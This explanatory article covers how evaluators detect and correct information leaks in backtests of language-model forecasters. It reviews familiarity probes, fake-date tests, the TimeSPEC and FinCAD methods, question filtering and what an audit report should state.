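The planted leaks partly support the formula. When Zhang and Stadie grouped the questions by how wrong the copy without the outcomes had been, the saving was 13 times larger in the hardest group than in the easiest, but the formula overestimated the saving in the hardest group. The formula did worse when they grouped questions by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand. In the most uncertain third, 16 reports per question produced no saving, although the formula predicted 0.125. The formula also assumes that memory never misleads the model. Its arithmetic holds for any forecast that moves a given distance towards the truth, but it can't predict how far a particular memory will move a forecast.

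An average also can't show which forecasts moved. Suppose a test estimates that leaks lowered the model's error by an average of 0.04 per question over 200 questions. The model might have fully remembered about 22 outcomes as surprising as the one in the table. Or, if its error without leaks would have been 0.24 on every question, moving all 200 forecasts 9% of the way toward the actual outcomes would lower the average error by the same amount.

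### Which of Li and colleagues' checks survive?

Li and colleagues found a gap between seen and unseen questions, but a before-and-after comparison like this can't measure leaks by itself. That objection needs adjusting when the test has an as-of date. The instruction forbids using anything the model learned after January 2023, so some of what Zhang and Stadie call recency would be a leak. But the unseen questions were also further in the future, so even a model that followed the instruction could show a gap.

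The estimate that the instruction closed about half the gap, from roughly 0.14 to 0.07, has the same weakness. If a model that fully followed the instruction would still have a gap of 0.05, leaks accounted for about 0.09 of the gap before the instruction and 0.02 after it. The instruction would then have removed more than three quarters of the leaks' effect.

Using the human forecasters as a control would exaggerate the leaks, because the humans could follow the news up to the day of each forecast. The models' better scores than the humans on seen questions are more useful evidence. Both groups answered the same questions, so recency doesn't undermine this comparison, but it assumes that the models aren't better forecasters.

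The comparison of DeepSeek-V3.2 with GPT-5.1 is the most reliable, because GPT-5.1 can serve as a control for the late-2024 outcomes that only DeepSeek could have seen. DeepSeek's error was 0.094 higher on questions about later outcomes, which neither model could have seen, than on questions about the late-2024 ones. GPT-5.1's error was 0.006 higher, so the estimated leak is 0.088. This estimate covers only what DeepSeek gained from its later cutoff, because GPT-5.1 could still have used forbidden news from before September 2024. It is probably also based on few questions.

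Li and colleagues' quarterly plot is also still a valid method, because a gradual effect of recency wouldn't make each model suddenly worse at its own cutoff. To rely on it, they would need to give intervals for the two jumps and show that similar jumps don't appear at other dates.

### Asking the model what it recalls

An evaluator can also test a model's memory directly. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". They read the probability it gave each answer and calculated

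familiarity = probability of "up" + probability of "down".

The result is close to 1 if the model commits to a direction and close to 0 if it answers "unknown". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999. The share price rose by as much as 318% that day, after news of a government loan to make drug ingredients.

Familiarity fell sharply at the model's December 2023 cutoff. It was at least 0.95 for 23% of the company-and-date pairs from 2012 to 2023, but stayed below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries about 2024.

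High familiarity means that the model commits to an answer, whether or not the answer is right. The recalled direction weakly predicted actual returns before the cutoff. A one-standard-deviation rise in the recall signal went with a rise of about 3% of a standard deviation in returns.

Gao and colleagues then tested whether this memory affected forecasts. They gave the model 91,357 news headlines and asked whether each was good, bad or neutral for the share price. A one-step better rating was associated with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher where familiarity was zero, and 0.30 points higher where it was one. The pattern was similar but weaker when the model predicted companies' investment spending from transcripts of investor calls.

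They take the difference as evidence that the model used its memory. But the model is probably most familiar with days that got heavy news coverage, and headlines may move prices more on those days anyway. The 2024 results don't rule this out. Familiarity no longer had a significant effect, but it was so close to zero throughout that there was almost no variation to test.

The 2024 results also show that a simple before-and-after check can mislead. A rating one step better went with a return 0.21 points higher before the cutoff and 0.44 points higher in 2024, so comparing only those figures would have shown no sign of leaks.

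Familiarity is measured separately for each question, so an auditor can use it to decide which forecasts need closer attention. It can't show that the model used its memory in a particular forecast. For example, a model with no memory of the next day would also have called the headline "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients" good news. The test of whether memory affected forecasts gives one result for the whole set and doesn't estimate how much of the accuracy came from memory.

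Zhang and Stadie use another test for partial memory. They ask a question in several wordings, average the forecasts, and check whether high forecasts tend to be not high enough and low ones not low enough. A partial pull towards the truth would produce that pattern, but the test can't detect perfect recall because it leaves no error. Overconfidence can hide the pattern, so the evaluator has to correct for it first. On Qwen3.5, the evidence of leaks was significant with one correction method but not with another, so they recommend the test only as a secondary check.

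### Changing the date

The interest-rate forecasts described earlier come from the first of two fake-date tests that the Bank of Russia published. In that test, Eliseev and Seleznev keep the statistics and the as-of date the same and change only the prompt's statement of today's date, from the real date to one far in the future. A model that obeys the instruction should make the same forecasts in both cases.

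The second test moves the as-of date from May 2002 to May 2005, the real date of the forecast, so the model is allowed to use anything known by then. It can then draw on what it learned about the economy of 2005, whereas with a future date it has little beyond the statistics. If its forecasts differ between the real date and the future one, its accuracy on past dates may depend on background knowledge that it won't have when it forecasts the real future.

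This is the recency problem again, and an evaluator would want to know about it even if the model remembered no outcomes. All three models failed both tests. A model that failed the first test could fail the second because of leaks, missing background knowledge, or both.

Passing both tests wouldn't guarantee that a model's forecasts are free of leaks. Because the tests compare sets of repeated forecasts, they also can't show whether a single forecast came from memory.

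*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) combines date changes with questions about what the model recalls. In the main test, a model receives one month's US economic statistics, as first published, and writes eight predictions about the market. Jia compares how often it predicts a fall for 11 crisis months, such as October 2008, and for 36 calm months. The gap between the two rates should grow if the date prompts the model to recall the crisis.

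Adding the date to otherwise unlabelled statistics had this effect in all six models from 2026 and in four of the five from 2025. It had no significant effect in the three models from 2024 for which Jia could measure it.

Jia also gave the statistics false dates, five and a half years off. The models' pessimism often followed the false date instead of the figures. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference between crisis and calm months was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the predictions by the false date than by the true one.

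The test detects knowledge of a period, which can include both what people knew at the time and what they learned later. The date effect therefore doesn't prove that a model broke an instruction. By October 2008, Lehman Brothers' failure was public knowledge, so an informed forecaster would also have become more pessimistic on learning the date.

Jia also found that a model can remember outcomes without using them in its predictions. Llama 3.1 70B recalled market movements up to its cutoff, but adding the date didn't significantly change its predictions. High familiarity therefore isn't enough to show that a forecast contains a leak.

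The recall questions raise a problem for the jump method too, because models' usable memory often ended before their official cutoffs. GPT-5.5 could recall little about market movements after June 2025, six months before the December cutoff at which Zhang and Stadie found their jump. Both results could be right, since a model's memory of major news events may extend to later dates than its memory of monthly market movements. But Zhang and Stadie's estimate assumes that the official date is correct to within about a month, and Jia's result gives reason to doubt that.

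The way a provider runs a model can affect the result. When Jia ran Qwen3.6-27B at higher numerical precision, the effect of adding the date fell from 19.3 percentage points to 5.6 and was no longer significant. An evaluator should therefore test the same configuration that produced the backtest. Testing a mid-priced commercial model cost between $19 and $30, but the test measures the model's behaviour across dozens of months and can't identify which individual answers are contaminated.

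## What should an evaluator do once leaks are confirmed?

An evaluator who has confirmed leaks can recompute the score, have the model answer again under tighter controls, weaken the model's memory, or replace the test. The choice depends partly on where the leaks came from.

Leaks from retrieved sources are easier to repair than leaks from the model's memory, because the evaluator can remove the source and run the forecast again. Alur and colleagues excluded web pages that repeatedly leaked information, including Wikipedia articles about chess players and pages of share prices.

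### Recomputing the score

The quickest response is to recompute the score without the leaks. When Alur and colleagues removed everything their judge had flagged, their Brier score on ForecastBench rose from 0.1159 to 0.1161. They then assumed that the system had no skill on questions with at least five flags and replaced its forecasts on those questions with 0.5, which gave a score of 0.1166.

If the flagged leaks had produced much of the system's accuracy, removing them would have raised the error by more than this. But the second check is milder than its "worst-case" label suggests. Replacing an average forecast with 0.5, which scores 0.25, adds about 0.134 to the error on that question. The error across the benchmark rose by only 0.0007, so roughly one forecast in 190 was replaced, unless the replaced forecasts had scored unusually badly to begin with. A forecaster without leaked information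 can also score worse than 0.25. On live prediction markets, the same system without search averaged 0.3609 on the 64 markets that closed.

Dropping forecasts can also change a score for reasons unrelated to leaks. The system makes ten forecasts per question, and their average scores better than one picked at random (0.1140 against 0.1182). Dropping a few of the ten would therefore make the score slightly worse even if they contained no leaks. To allow for this, an evaluator can drop the same number of unflagged forecasts at random, several times, and compare those scores with the score after dropping the flagged ones.

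Neither check covers the leaks that the judge missed, which may well outnumber the ones it caught. If missed leaks revealed the outcome on 2% of questions, they would have lowered the score by about 0.0023, more than ten times the change in the first check.

Recomputing the score is pointless when leaks are widespread. The flags on gpt-oss-120b affected 57% of the benchmark's questions. Replacing its forecasts on those questions with 0.5 would move its score from 0.1076 to about 0.19, assuming it scored near its average on the rest. Every other model in that comparison scored between those two figures.

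### Regenerating the answer

TimeSPEC, a method from Zhang and colleagues, has the model forecast again from evidence that has passed a date check. It has five phases:

1. The *generator* runs a date-filtered search and writes a draft forecast with a rationale.
2. The *supervisor* splits the rationale into claims and checks when each became public.
3. If any claim is too late, the *regenerator* writes a new forecast. It receives the approved claims, the earlier search results and the earlier queries, so that it can search for something different.
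4. The *resupervisor* checks the new rationale and discards any claims that are still too late.
5. The *aggregator* makes the final forecast from the task description and all the approved claims.

The first version of their paper, from February 2026, compares TimeSPEC with two simpler prompts, one that doesn't mention the as-of date and one that tells the model to respect it. Claude Sonnet 4 made all the forecasts. Weighted leakage is the share of the claims' total influence that comes from leaked claims. Rank correlation is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random rankings.

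| Task | Measure | No date | Date instruction | TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court rulings | Weighted leakage | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| | Brier score | 0.205 | 0.201 | 0.228 |
| Basketball salaries | Weighted leakage | 24.0% | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| | Average error | 25.6% | 34.4% | 37.9% |
| Stock rankings | Weighted leakage | 17.1% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| | Rank correlation | 0.543 | 0.523 | 0.167 |

Zhang and colleagues report that TimeSPEC reduces leakage by 75% to 99%, but that range covers only salaries and stocks and compares TimeSPEC with a prompt that gave no date. An evaluator who already gives the date would see reductions of 64% and 97%. On court rulings, leakage was slightly higher with TimeSPEC, though it stayed below 1% throughout.

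Accuracy fell on all three tasks, most sharply on stocks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop on stocks to losing knowledge of the pandemic, which no forecaster had in December 2019. Some of the drop may also come from losing legitimate evidence. In one ranking of five companies, TimeSPEC put Fortinet fourth, although its shares went on to do best. It ranked Fortinet low partly because the approved claims included no revenue figures for the company. They did include its earnings per share for the third quarter of 2019, and Fortinet would have published its revenue at the same time.

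### Does TimeSPEC clean the forecast or only the trace?

The aggregator is the same model with the same memory. Its prompt names the player, the companies or the court case, and tells the model to add nothing from its own knowledge. This is another instruction to ignore what the model knows, and TimeSPEC exists because such instructions are unreliable. The prompt therefore can't guarantee that the forecast rests on verified information, although Zhang and colleagues say it does.

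The stock results show that leakage in a model's rationales can fall sharply with little change in the accuracy of its forecasts. The date instruction cut weighted leakage from 17.1% to 3.4%, but the rank correlation fell only from 0.543 to 0.523. Most of the model's advantage apparently didn't depend on the late facts it had been stating.

TimeSPEC lowered the correlation much further, so it did change the forecasts. The remaining correlation of 0.167 is still better than chance. The average correlation of 100 random rankings of five stocks has a standard error of 0.05, so 0.167 is more than three standard errors above zero, although the true uncertainty is larger because the rankings all cover the same six months. Skill or memory could explain the remaining correlation.

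A salary forecast for the basketball player Malcolm Brogdon is similarly ambiguous. TimeSPEC predicted $21.0 million a year, and he signed for $21.25 million two weeks after the as-of date. League executives had projected $15 million to $21 million. The rationale relied mainly on his playing statistics and the salary cap. TimeSPEC's average error across all players was 37.9%, so it was bound to get close on some of them by luck, but it would also have got close if it had recalled the contract.

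Zhang and colleagues tested whether forecasts follow from their rationales. They removed the stated prediction from each rationale, gave the rest to the same model along with the task, and asked for a new forecast. For court rulings and salaries, the new forecasts differed from the originals by less than 0.3% on average. However, a model that has memorized a contract would repeat its forecast whether or not the rationale supported it. An evaluator could learn more by altering the claims to support a different salary and checking whether the forecast moves toward it. An evaluator could also give the approved claims to a model trained before the as-of date, though an older model may use them less well.

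Even if the final forecast is clean, its score measures the five-phase system's performance, not how well the original forecaster would have done without leaks.

### Subtracting the memory

Another approach acts on the model while it writes. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) describes one such method, FinCAD, for trading backtests in which a model reads price data and decides whether to buy, sell or hold a share.

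A language model chooses each token by giving every candidate a score. FinCAD computes the scores twice, once with the financial data in the prompt and once with a prompt that leaves out the data and urges the model to recall what happened. It then combines them:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from recall.

Suppose "buy" and "hold" are the only options. With the data, "buy" scores 2 and "hold" scores 1, which gives "buy" a 73% chance. From recall alone, "buy" scores 3 and "hold" scores 1. With α = 1, the adjusted scores are 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 for "buy" and 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 for "hold", so the chance of "buy" falls to 50%.

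The strength α varies by company and date. The program has the model complete a sentence such as "After 1 March 2015, Nvidia stock went" and measures how strongly the model favours "up" or "down". It raises α only when the model is more confident than usual for that company. This is meant to remove only the model's memory of particular dates, and not a general belief that Nvidia is a strong business.

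Li, Wang and Ma tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows, in thousands of dollars, what $100,000 became for two of them. The training data for both models could have included prices for 2010–2020, but not for 2025.

| Model | Stock | 2010–2020 | With FinCAD | 2025 | With FinCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Nvidia | 1,089 | 237 | 128 | 128 |
| | Microsoft | 652 | 255 | 100 | 108 |
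| | Pool | 1,027 | 753 | 81 | 73 |
| | Boston Beer | 415 | 412 | 69 | 76 |
| Phi-4 | Nvidia | 1,300 | 813 | 109 | 109 |
| | Microsoft | 548 | 554 | 112 | 112 |
| | Pool | 901 | 928 | 67 | 74 |
| | Boston Beer | 692 | 562 | 55 | 64 |

As one would hope, FinCAD cut Qwen's final balance for 2010–2020 by an average of 45% and Phi-4's by 19% across five very large companies, but changed the 2025 balances little. For the two smaller companies, Pool and Boston Beer, the 2025 balances moved by roughly 10% to 16%, although the models had no memory of 2025 to remove.

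A lower return is also weak evidence that FinCAD removed foreknowledge. An investor who bought Nvidia shares in 2010 and held them would have ended with $1,379,000, more than Qwen made before the correction. Qwen's return may have fallen to $237,000 partly because FinCAD removed sound reasons for keeping a rising stock.

A better test is whether the corrected backtest predicts how models rank on unseen dates. Li, Wang and Ma ranked eleven models by their return relative to volatility when trading an S&P 500 index fund. They averaged the correlation between the 2010–2020 and 2025 rankings over every group of seven models. FinCAD raised this average from 0.779 to 0.846. Two simpler remedies lowered it, hiding company names to 0.547 and a more forceful instruction to 0.482.

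The improvement depends on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Recalculating from the published figures shows that FinCAD raises the correlation from about 0.81 to 0.87 across all eleven models, but lowers it from about 0.94 to 0.89 when Qwen2.5-14B is excluded. The paper reports that FinCAD helped in ten of the eleven tests that each left out one model, but all ten included Qwen2.5-14B.

FinCAD also needs the scores for every candidate token, which an evaluator can get from an open model but generally not from a commercial one. Li, Wang and Ma describe the removal as partial and did not test larger models.

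### Training the model to notice late facts

Ding and colleagues change the model itself. In their method, GPT-5.4 reads an answer written for a given as-of date, explains which facts came after that date, and gives a verdict. They then train a smaller model to produce such critiques. In use, the smaller model answers without writing a critique first.

Before training, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave the right date 76.8% of the time when asked when an event after the as-of date happened. Training on critiques reduced this to 0.8%, while training on examples of good answers reduced it to 35.5%. The rate for the 14-billion-parameter version fell from 69.8% to 5.8%.

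This test can't show that the model learned to judge dates, because a model that always answered "I don't know", as the prompt allowed, would score a perfect 0%. Training could have taught it to answer that way, because every as-of date fell 1, 14 or 30 days before the event and the critiques therefore marked any specific date as wrong. Adding questions with as-of dates after the event would expose a model that had only learned to refuse. Such a model would be no use for forecasting, which requires a probability.

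The results from the second task, writing facts about a topic as of a past date, are more convincing. The share of leaked claims fell from 21.8% to 14.0% for the smaller model and from 23.3% to 11.8% for the larger one, while the share of accurate claims rose by more than four points for both. When Ding and colleagues replaced the critiques with general fact-checking that ignored dates, the smaller model's leak rate went back up to 22.0%.

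Neither task involved forecasting. A model trained to keep late facts out of its answers might still use them, and an auditor would then find less evidence of this in its traces. After such training, or after using FinCAD, the evaluator should repeat the tests for implicit leaks, such as the comparison with a control model, instead of relying on rereading the traces.

### Changing the questions

All these repairs leave some doubt about what the model still remembers. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using questions the model can't have learned about. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) drops a question for a particular model if the question's estimated start date comes before that model's training cutoff. This is stricter than checking when the question resolved, because it also excludes cases where the model could have learned the news leading up to the outcome.

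Without search, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 69.2% of the 120 questions before this filter and 52.7% of those left after it. These percentages imply that the filter removed 65 questions and left 55, and that the model had correctly answered 54 (83%) of those removed. Some of the difference may not be due to leakage, because older questions may be easier for other reasons.

Filtering makes the accuracy estimate less precise. With 55 questions left, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 40% to 65%. GPT-4o has a much earlier cutoff, so 118 questions remained for it, and the two models' filtered scores come from different sets of questions. A fair comparison would use only the questions that remained for every model.

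To limit retrieved leaks, Chi and colleagues also replaced the web with a stored collection of 14,141 dated articles and let models search only those from before the forecast date. Accuracy across six models averaged 68.8% with this search, compared with 88.8% with the live web, where the outcomes were already available. The stored collection also lets other researchers repeat the test later with the same evidence, as long as the article dates are right.

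Live questions rule out both kinds of leak. On the 64 live markets that closed, Alur and colleagues found that their system with search scored 0.1002, against 0.1111 for the market price. The difference is encouraging but not statistically significant. If the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.1, an evaluator needs about 780 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01. Markets that close within days may also differ from those people most want forecasts for.

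Waiting for questions to resolve is less of a burden if the evaluator starts early. A team can use backtests to choose between designs while recording forecasts on open questions, then base its public claims on those forecasts.

### Changing the model

Developers can also train a model only on text from before the as-of date. In principle this prevents both explicit and implicit remembered leaks, because the model never saw the later information. It works only if the training text is dated correctly, and web pages that publishers have since updated cause the same problem here as in search. Later stages of training can also introduce later information, for example if the developer uses answers written by a newer model.

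The larger drawback is that the result applies to a different forecaster. A model trained only on text from before 2015 has less to learn from than a current model, and developers are unlikely to spend as much on training it. Its score can show that a forecasting method works without hindsight, but not how well today's best model would forecast. It may be more useful as a control, or as the model that makes the final forecast from TimeSPEC's approved claims.

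An evaluator can get much the same result without new training by choosing an existing model with an early cutoff. Alur and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 as their main model because its training data ended in October 2023, well before the events in their tests. Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly better on their market questions, but its training data ran to March 2025, and some of those questions had as-of dates in January 2025. Using o3 protected the backtest from remembered outcomes, so their audit could concentrate on search results.

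### What the audit report should state

Whichever response the evaluator chooses, readers need enough detail to judge it. Chi and colleagues set a useful example by scoring three things separately: whether the forecast was right, whether its sources were relevant, and whether its reasoning identified the events that turned out to matter. When models had to draw up a graph of causes as well as search, they produced reasoning that could be scored, but their average accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.4%, a conflict that a combined score would have hidden.

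However, their reasoning score doesn't test for leaks. It compares the forecast with a list of events that another model compiled after the outcome, so a forecaster that remembered those events would score well.

A leak audit should likewise keep the forecast score, the leaks found in the text and the evidence of implicit leaks apart. It should start with the criterion for a leak and state whether reviewers read raw traces, summaries or rationales. With invented numbers, the statement might read:

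> A claim counted as a leak if it first became public after the as-of date. Predictions and known schedules did not count. An automated reviewer read 1,000 raw traces, one per question, and flagged 60. Two people read all 60 and confirmed leaks in 18. They also read a random 400 of the 940 unflagged traces and found 2 leaks. An estimated 23 of the 1,000 traces contain a leak (95% interval: 20 to 35). The Brier score was 0.142 as run, 0.144 without the 18 confirmed traces, and 0.146 with their forecasts replaced by 0.5. The estimated gain from memory, based on a comparison with an older model, was 0.03 (95% interval: −0.01 to 0.07). The Brier score was 0.171 on 150 questions from after the training cutoff.

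The estimate of 23 is the 18 confirmed leaks plus about 5 among the unflagged traces (940 × 2/400). These figures show that the leaks people found barely affected the score, but that memory could have improved it by as much as 0.07 without appearing in the traces. A reader given only the leak rate of about 2% would not know about this larger uncertainty.
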